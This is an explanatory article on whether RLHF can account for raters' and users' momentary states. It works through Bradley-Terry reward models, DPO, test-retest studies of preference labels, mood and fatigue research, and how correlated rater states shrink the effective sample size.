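# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback account for a person's momentary state?

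## How preference training works and where a person's state enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people are likely to prefer. People compare answers and record which is better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) calls it the dominant paradigm for aligning large language models with human values. The method normally treats each judgement as a measurement of a fixed preference, although what a person wants from an answer can depend on their state when they ask.

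Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Sunday night that she has fallen behind at work and her manager has noticed. She is overwhelmed and wants comfort, and a numbered plan would feel like one more demand. On Wednesday morning she types the same words, but she is calm and wants the plan. If one answer offers comfort and the other a plan, which should be labeled as better in the training data?

*TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, includes a profile of a user much like her who, when upset, needs to feel heard before accepting practical suggestions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the example, the word's meaning changes for the same person over three days.

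In *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation*, Pauw, Sauter and colleagues (2025) had 208 participants hold eight-minute conversations in which one person told another about something upsetting. The tellers then watched the recording in 20-second fragments and rated how strong their emotion had been and what support they had wanted. Stronger emotion went with more desire for comfort and also for help in seeing the situation differently (which is not quite the same as a plan), though the researchers had expected less desire for that help. An overwhelmed person may well want both, and then the problem is which to offer first and how much of each.

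### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning, training a pretrained model on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers that people had written.

Next came the reward model, which used about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt a paid contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each pair is a preference label. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices:

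$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

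Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters here. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every answer's score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Likewise, a cheerful mood that raises a rater's opinion of both answers by the same amount doesn't affect the label. A mood can affect it only if it shifts the rater's opinion of one answer more than the other, as it does when one offers comfort and the other a plan.

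The last stage is policy optimisation. "Policy" here means the language model seen as a rule $\pi$ for choosing answers. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps to preserve variety. The ideal solution has a simple form:

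$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

That is, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose raters pick comfort over the plan 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy then offers comfort about 98% of the time. Because a modest majority in the labels becomes almost uniform behaviour, what produced that majority matters a good deal. Real training only approximates this optimum, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and takes a lot of computation even to estimate. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to approximate the optimum.

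Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward.

### The stable-preference assumption

Rafailov and colleagues state the standard premise that some latent reward $r^*(x,y)$ generates the preferences and that the training set is a static sample of them. The reward is a function of only the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so it doesn't include who was judging or what state they were in. This is the stable-preference assumption, which treats labels as noisy readings of one fixed preference. It enters with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the KL-penalised objective and DPO inherit it.

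The assumption allows a person to give different answers at different times. Someone who picks comfort on six occasions out of ten fits the formula, provided the odds are the same on each occasion. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticize current practice, accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also think that many tasks where one answer is clearly better plausibly meet the assumption.

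Trouble starts when the odds move with something that the data do not record, a hidden context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write this by giving the reward a third ingredient, the rater's state $s$:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)$$

A reward model without $s$ as an input fits the average of $p_s$ over the raters' states. If those states were similar, the average is close to a single fixed preference and the ordinary formula introduces little error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have not measured how much raters' states affect real labels. They note that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but usually lack direct measures of the rater's state, workload, breaks and what the rater had just read.

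Some of a person's state still reaches the reward model through the text. If the woman writes that she feels overwhelmed, those words are part of $x$, and the model's score can depend on them. The assumption fails only for the part of her state that is missing from the text.

Preference training also assumes that the reward stays fixed over time. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert traces this assumption to control theory, where a given action in a given situation returns a fixed number. Lambert adds that reward modelling treats a person's successive labels as independent, even though preferences can shift over a long run of examples.

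### State, trait and drift

A momentary state covers a person's mood, fatigue, stress and immediate situation, and lasts from minutes to days, whereas a trait stays much the same over months or years. *Music Lessons for the Study of Affect* reviews work reporting that the emotional part of a state, transient affect, tends to pass quickly for fear, disgust and shame but can persist for hours or days for joy and sadness.

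States and traits are hard to separate completely. Keller, Yanagida and colleagues (2025), in *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?*, describe states as momentary occurrences and traits as lasting dispositions, but they also discuss a theory on which a trait is simply the distribution of a person's states. On that view, an anxious person is someone whose anxious moments are frequent or strong. In one classroom study they cite, differences between students accounted for 32% of the variance in momentary anxiety and 21% of the variance in boredom. Most of the rest was variation within the same student from one moment to the next. These figures measure feelings, not preferences between answers, so they suggest only that there is a lot of momentary variation that could influence a judgement.

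A personalised reward model fitted to one user's labels could learn a trait, such as her preference for short answers, and still not distinguish between labels she gave in different states on different days.

Preference drift is a lasting change in what a person or population prefers. For example, after a year of using chatbots, someone might come to dislike reassurance from them in any mood. The literature uses "drift" more loosely. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, says that preferences drift both during and after labelling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "annotator drift" for any change in labels over time and lists calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy. A rater who grows harsher through a tiring Friday afternoon can leave the same record for that day as a rater who has permanently raised their standards. Showing both raters the same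 items on Monday would help to tell them apart, because the effect of tiredness should have passed by then.

### The rater and the user

The example so far has involved one person, but ordinary RLHF involves two: a rater, usually paid, who labels answers, and a user, who talks to the finished model for their own purposes. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to judge answers to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers. To limit costs, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second label to offset any effect of that contractor's mood.

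A paid rater's state usually distorts the labels, because later users don't benefit from judgments shaped by a contractor's tiredness or by something distressing the contractor had just read. A user's state may be useful information, since it affects what would help that user. How to keep raters' states out of the labels and whether to include users' states in the reward are therefore separate questions, and a good answer to one may be useless for the other.

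Sometimes the person using the model also labels its answers. Lambert shows one interface in which ChatGPT users choose between two completions, and another in which people vote an answer up or down. If the woman labels an answer this way on Sunday night, her label is accurate about that night and becomes misleading only when training applies it to Wednesday.

When the rater is not the person who wrote the prompt, the rater has to guess what that person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer the writer's intent, and acknowledged that the contractors could not see the context in which the prompt arose. The instructions for the final evaluations suggested deciding borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant helping with the task. That question is sensible for comparing summaries of an article, but when the prompt comes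 from someone in distress, raters who use it may judge by their own mood.

People often do not state what they need, either. *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support* found that people asked for information directly but sought emotional support indirectly, by disclosing events, thoughts and feelings. Readers are also poor at inferring which kind of support someone wants. In the first experiment of *I hear you (not)* (2018), 187 people described a personal worry to a camera as if on a video call to a friend. Those told to seek comfort used more emotion words, while those told to seek a new perspective talked more about how they judged the situation. The effects were modest. In two further experiments, with 200 and 224 participants, online readers saw stories that varied in these ways and concluded, whichever version they read, that the teller mainly wanted comfort. Even explicit requests for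 the reader's view did not make them infer a stronger wish for a new perspective. Their guess is a reasonable default, since people in distress mostly report wanting comfort. It fails when they want something else, and a label sensitive to state would need to catch those cases.

Guessing the emotion itself is also hard. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Six strangers then guessed the writer's emotions for each post. Their average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed emotions and false guesses, was about 0.3. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 reached about 0.4. Some confusion is inevitable with so many categories, and the writers were labelling posts up to a year old, so these scores are a rough guide to how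 well a rater could read a live prompt, but they give little reason to think that a rater can reliably identify the user's state.

### Where a state can enter

A person's state first enters preference training when a rater compares answers. What the rater feels, and what they imagine the user feels, both influence the choice. These feelings are not recorded with the choice, so they become hidden context, and training cannot distinguish their influence from a judgement about the answers.

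A developer can instead give the reward model the person's state $s$ as an input, using a self-report, an estimate from the conversation or some other signal. The model then computes $r(x,y,s)$ and can score comfort higher on Sunday and the plan higher on Wednesday. This requires someone to have recorded the user's state alongside the labels, rather than the state of a contractor in the middle of a shift.

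A person's state can also enter through the reward used to optimise the policy. If the reward depends on the state $s$, the formula for the ideal policy keeps the same form, with $s$ added throughout. But the policy can use this only if it also has some evidence of the state when the user asks. A policy that sees only the prompt can do no better than maximise the reward averaged over states, so the user's needs on Sunday and Wednesday are again averaged together, even if the reward model distinguished them.

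Finally, a user's state can enter through their later reactions. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeatedly collect comparisons and train the policy, so what users choose or vote for after one round can shape the next. *RLVER* (2025) links reactions to training more directly by using emotion scores as the reward for training an empathetic agent. The answer then partly produces the user's state, and training favours answers that raise the score.

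## How much one person's judgements change between occasions

The most direct way to check the assumption that preferences are stable is to show people the same two answers again and see whether they choose the same one. The share of comparisons on which they do is their test-retest agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which is mainly about predicting when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants returned after three days and rejudged 75 pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward model only on the strong preferences.

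These participants were judging answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, so guessing what somebody else wanted can't explain the changes. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially. But the scale included "about the same", so a move from a slight preference to a tie counted as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval around 68% would run from roughly 57% to 77% if they were independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because they came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance.

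What would 68% mean if it were exact? Suppose a person chooses one answer with the same probability $p$ on every occasion. Ignoring ties, the chance that two choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.8$ this is 68%, so a fixed preference of 80 to 20 would produce the observed agreement. The woman who wants comfort when she is overwhelmed and a plan when she is calm could produce it too. Suppose she never wavers within either state, is calm 80% of the time, and her states on the two days are unrelated. Her agreement is then also $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, but unlike the first person's, her choices depend entirely on her state. Telling the two people apart would require knowing their states on both days. The first person would agree with themselves 68% of the time whether or not the states matched, while the woman would agree with herself whenever they matched and never when they differed.

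Some other judgements of chatbot answers are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two answers swapped. Of the 24 repeats, 16 received the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating moved by more than one point. The raters often disagreed about meaning, so their ratings weren't steady just because the pairs were easy to judge.

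These results are not enough to conclude that preferences are unstable and similarity judgements are stable. The similarity judgements were repeated within the same round of rating, so a person's state had little time to change and they might have remembered their first answer. A one-point move in similarity also counts as near agreement, whereas the three-day test counted a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a change.

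### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in people's ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers out of 100, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers matched similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

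Neither figure is a test-retest rate. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two answers were not identical, so raters may sometimes have had good reason to judge them differently. The PRISM rate also rises to about 55% in a wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. The 240 cases include 106 in which the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought a rater should.

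The two prompts in each of the other three pairs make the same request in different words, so these pairs are a better test. In 29.2% of the 281 observations on them, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points, and in 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to the two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average rating of that request also differed by 15 points between versions, so part of the change was a shared reaction to the wording. For a question about reverse-engineering an app, the averages were only one point apart, yet 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points. These changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so a shared reaction to the wording does not explain them.

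Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 exact repeats from PRISM, in which one person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, averaging 35. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the sample doesn't measure how often exact repeats receive different scores. They sorted the possible causes of the differences into four groups.

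Two of the groups come from older research on surveys and decisions. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political question at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. As a result, people may choose A over B when comparing them directly but give B the higher number when rating each one separately.

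| Suggested cause | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

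The sorting depends on the researchers' interpretation. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgement might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference. They classed all 18 repeats on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. The uniform result follows largely from how they defined the category.

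The table has no row for mood, but mood could explain cases in any of its four rows. The same person might rate a chirpy greeting 10 when irritable and 100 when in a good mood. Someone tired might not notice that an answer merely repeats the prompt. A person's state might also determine whether they find a neutral reply balanced or evasive.

The most quoted result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency for this result. They divided the variance of a person's PluriHarms ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. The less consistent half of raters scored content about 13 points less harmful on average.

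That is a large effect, but it is better evidence of how much the choice of raters matters than of how much one rater changes. The measure compares ratings of different prompts, so someone who scores everything in one theme near 100 will look very consistent, while someone who draws fine distinctions within it may not. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of their inconsistency. Causes that vary within a person, such as momentary state, could therefore contribute to it, but random error would give the same result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

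### Changes over weeks

Over longer periods, a person's judgements may also change because their preferences drift. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, followed 160 people for 13 weeks, partly so that the simulated users in a benchmark would change their preferences about as often as real people do. The participants completed seven surveys roughly two weeks apart and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, daily routine and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before the experience and again at the next survey.

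Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5% of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 69.6% if a one-point move is enough and falling to 6.6% if four points are required. Small movements over two weeks were therefore normal, and large ones were uncommon.

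The events may not have caused the changes in preference. The estimate excludes events that participants cancelled or delayed, so there is no comparison with fortnights in which the planned experience didn't happen, and ordinary instability could account for part of the 17.5%. Participants also chose preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably makes the figure higher than it would be for six preferences chosen at random. Liking crowds or spicy food is also quite different from preferring one chatbot answer to another.

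The data are still useful here, partly because 139 of the 160 participants said they worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble the people who label answers professionally. Participants also rated the same event-related preferences again in later surveys. If a rating jumped after an event, a return to its old level two weeks later would suggest a momentary state, while a rating that stayed at its new level would suggest drift. Someone could use the released ratings to check which was more common.

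### How much of the variation comes from state?

Li and colleagues cite *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that state can outweigh trait in how people behave online. Harry, Ngong and colleagues collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum. Two software tools extracted features from the text, one mainly by matching words against dictionaries and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then used the features to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the person who wrote the post. This gave every post a score on 26 dimensions, including neuroticism, achievement and attitudes to risk.

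The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{trait})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{trait}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{state}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Stable differences between people accounted for 26–28% of the variance, depending on the tool. Harry and colleagues concluded that the other 72–74% was within people and described it as state. But that share also includes error, and their data can't separate the two.

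With only three posts per person, the trait share is also too high. Suppose people did not differ at all and every score was random with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of three scores would still vary from person to person, with variance $\sigma^2/3$. Anyone who mistook that for stable differences would get a trait share of

$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma^2/3 + \sigma^2} = 25\%$$

which is almost the published figure. Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have produced more scattered results across the 26 dimensions. In a sample this large, though, noise of this kind would give about 25% on every one of them. They do acknowledge that their estimate of the trait share is inflated and likely to be an upper bound.

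*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, removed the bias and estimated that differences between people account for about 1% of the variance, averaged over five personality traits. Taken at face value, this means that trait is almost irrelevant and that state and error together account for the other 99%. However, it would be odd if people's personalities had almost no effect on what they write. In the classroom research described earlier, differences between students accounted for 32% of the variance in momentary anxiety.

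A likelier explanation is that the Reddit scores measure people poorly. When Harry and colleagues compared their two tools' scores for the same dimension, the average correlation was only 0.06. The tools' overall profiles of a post correlated at 0.71, but this could be simply because some questionnaire scales run higher than others for everyone. The scores do partly reflect context, since posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general one. But people write about different things in those forums, so topic and mood are hard to separate. The 72–74% figure is therefore poor evidence of how much state affects behaviour, and it doesn't concern preferences between answers.

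Harry and colleagues also tested how models respond to a description of the user. Three language models gave similar answers whether the prompt described someone distressed or someone driven and assertive, but three reward models scored identical answers differently depending on the description. Compared with no description, the distressed profile raised one reward model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's by 1.12. The researchers infer that training with the first would favour vulnerable users and training with the second would neglect them. This doesn't follow, because adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, as the previous section explained. To show that the description matters for training, one would have to check whether it changes which of two answers scores higher.

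There is little direct evidence that people want different answers in different states, and most of it is self-reported. Tsai, Cherng and colleagues (2026), in *Moodie*, surveyed 15 people with a strong fear of missing out who had used a chatbot for emotional support, and showed them samples of comforting and practical replies. Eight preferred the comforting replies and five the practical ones, but participants also said that their preference varied with how they felt or the problem they faced. One wanted emotional support when overwhelmed and practical suggestions when calmer, almost exactly like the woman in the example. Another said that a practical, point-by-point reply had itself been calming, so practical replies may sometimes comfort people too.

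These participants described their own habits, and nobody compared their choices in different moods. Tsai and colleagues then built a chatbot that let users switch between the two kinds of reply, and ten people used it for a week. Most preferred emotional support, though they valued being able to switch. The researchers plan to analyse the chat logs, which could show when people switched and what they had just said about their feelings.

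### What inconsistency cannot show on its own

One reply is that preference models already allow for inconsistency. In a random utility model, the value a person gives an answer on each occasion is a fixed score plus a random draw, and they choose the answer with the higher total. If the draws are independent and follow a particular distribution, this produces the Bradley-Terry formula. On this view, 68% agreement is what moderate preferences would produce, so the model doesn't need to change.

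Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that reflect a changing balance of legitimate considerations, but say the model doesn't distinguish them from responses with no preference behind them (non-attitudes) or from variation that follows surface features such as wording or answer order. Developers could add terms for individual raters and items, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes call for different action. A developer might discard a non-attitude, but should change how they ask the question if it is producing constructed preferences, and fix the rating task if people are misunderstanding it.

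The random utility reply can hold even for non-attitudes, where people have no real opinion, at least when they choose between two answers. Someone who picks at random will choose each answer half the time, which shrinks the estimated gap between the scores without favouring either answer. The labels become misleading when people without an opinion fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer.

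Momentary states are a harder case for the model, because a mood usually lasts longer than a single label. If it affects a whole evening's choices, the random draws are no longer independent. Suppose one person gives 100 labels in an evening and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating that person's average preference, those labels are worth only about nine independent ones:

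$$\frac{100}{1 + 99 \times 0.1} \approx 9.2$$

Collecting more labels that evening would help very little, while collecting some on other days would help a lot.

Inattention could also explain inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. Habitual carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies. But attention can also lapse for ten minutes at the end of a long shift, and in that case the inattention is itself the effect of a momentary state.

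Their own tests have the same difficulty. They treat low agreement over time as a sign of a non-attitude, but a change of mood would also lower agreement. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

Comparing repeats on the same day with repeats on different days would help distinguish a lack of opinion from a passing mood. Having no opinion should reduce agreement about equally within a day and between days, whereas a mood that passes overnight should reduce it mainly between days. People may remember what they chose an hour ago, which would exaggerate the difference, so the same-day repeats would need many other items in between. None of these studies makes that comparison with the same people and the same answers. The three-day test has no same-day repeats, and the similarity study has no repeats on a later day.

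## How raters' mood, fatigue and stress could bias preference labels

The effects of raters' moods on their choices mostly cancel once a developer has enough labels, unless a state such as stress pushes many raters the same way. One reason to expect such a shared bias comes from social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, who argued in 1983 that people making a broad judgement often ask themselves how they feel and treat the feeling as information about whatever they are judging. A rater still upset by a distressing prompt might then mistake that unease for a reaction to the answer they are now rating.

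### Does mood change people's judgements?

*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes two experiments by Schwarz and Clore. In one, participants wrote about a good or bad event in their lives. In the other, a research assistant phoned students on sunny or rainy days. People in the better mood reported much higher life satisfaction. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the likely cause of the mood, which suggests that people discount a feeling once they know where it came from.

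Early studies found implausibly large effects of mood on life satisfaction. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) points out that the reported effect of rain was a drop of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. According to Lucas, these studies averaged only 11 participants per condition. Nine replications with samples five to ten times larger than the originals found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the earlier average.

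The weather result has fared worse. Simonsohn describes the effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as basically zero, though the survey paper is titled *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn't*. A study of almost a million Americans found no effect. But these surveys are a poor test of the theory, because weather changes most people's mood very little and the surveys did not measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that they don't refute it.

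Studies that measure or induce mood are more informative. Lucas cites one that followed people for three months and found that their moods varied considerably while their life satisfaction did not. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put most participants into a good or bad mood, but this had little or no effect on how they described their work, health and personality.

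People know their own lives and jobs well, though, and may rely on mood more when judging something unfamiliar or ambiguous. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* reports that induced sadness made ambiguous cues seem less pleasant, and that people who found them less pleasant were more likely to interpret them as signs of punishment. A reply to someone in distress is also open to interpretation, but nobody seems to have tested whether a rater's mood changes how they compare two of these replies.

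The direction of a mood's effect on ratings is also hard to predict. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* reviews some experiments in which people's judgments matched their mood and others in which they shifted the opposite way. In one, sitting in a pleasant room made students more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it looked worse by comparison. In another, people enjoyed funny film clips more after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one.

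A mood that affects a rater's opinion of both answers equally leaves a preference label unchanged, but it can change a rating out of 100 or an up or down vote.

### What fatigue does to repeated judgements

Decision fatigue is the idea that a long run of hard decisions makes people less willing to think, so they fall back on habits or the safest option. A famous study found that judges granted parole far more often in the morning or after a food break, but critics argued that the study probably overestimated the effect.

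Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, note that most researchers in this field had not fixed their analyses in advance, which left them free to find a pattern afterwards and call it fatigue. They fixed their own analyses in advance and studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, where the calls each nurse receives at a given time are essentially random. They compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with nurses who had just started an afternoon shift, and calls before breaks with calls after them. Tired nurses did not fall back on their usual urgency rating more often or rate calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22.

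The wider evidence is mixed. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies, and The Decision Lab's *Why do we make worse decisions at the end of the day?* reports that 45% of the tests in them found a significant effect. Chance would produce only about 5% if researchers reported every test, but flexibility in how they analysed their data could explain some of the excess.

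Judgements can shift during a long session for other reasons too. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li found that university assignments graded later in a sequence received lower marks and harsher comments. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* reports a difference of 3–4 points out of 100. Fatigue might explain this, but graders may also be adjusting their standards as they go. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, together covering every possible order. Early scores were close together, and later ones distinguished good items from bad more sharply, probably because workers had learned what range to expect. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that people checking facts online spent less time and searched less as a task went on, which could reflect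 fatigue, boredom or growing skill.

The closest evidence to preference labelling comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana over about two months. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels also grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the students were labelling automatically. However, given the mix of labels in the finished dataset, randomly ordered tweets would produce runs of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix could explain much of the increase.

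Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that tests and deadlines led the students to spread out their work in the later batches. It is therefore hard to tell whether the spacing or something else about those batches affected agreement. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute might also have been working side by side and conferring. High agreement is not good evidence that mood had no effect, since people in the same mood might make the same mistake.

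Some annotators think their state affects their labels. One worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said their mood, or something they had read, could change their answers that day. Another could keep going on most tasks but had to walk away from the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech.

Tired raters, like people with no opinion, do more harm when they take shortcuts than when they choose at random. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names length and confidence as two likely ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast raters, but this may miss much of the problem, because speed had no meaningful relationship with agreement in the Setswana project.

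### How a shared shift could pass through training

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain might change what raters prefer. They call the change in a rater's condition a rater state shift and describe two ways it could happen. Raters might carry strain from moderating abusive material on one project into ranking chatbot answers on another, or the ranking work itself might include prompts about violence, abuse or suicide. Journalists and researchers have documented severe strain among content moderators, but there is much less evidence about people who rank answers, and public sources rarely show how many people do both jobs.

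Suppose that raters in their ordinary state prefer a comforting answer to a plan with probability $p_0$, and that strain changes this to $p_0+\delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from strained raters, the overall probability is

$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

If $p_0$ is 0.50, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, the comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate of this rate more precise but does not bring the rate back to 50%.

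By contrast, moods that vary independently from label to label mostly average out. If each mood is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 0.15, the average shift across 1,000 labels will typically be about half a percentage point, and it shrinks as the number of labels grows. A shift in a consistent direction remains after averaging, even when the raters are independent of one another.

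Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may not be independent. The loss of information already described for one person's labels on a single evening then applies to whole groups. For groups of $n$ raters who give one label each, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the Kish design effect is

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of labels by $D$ gives the number of independent labels they are worth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 48. The standard error of a 50% preference rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. Hiring more people into the same five groups would hardly help, since the total could never exceed the equivalent of 50 independent labels. Hiring from new groups would.

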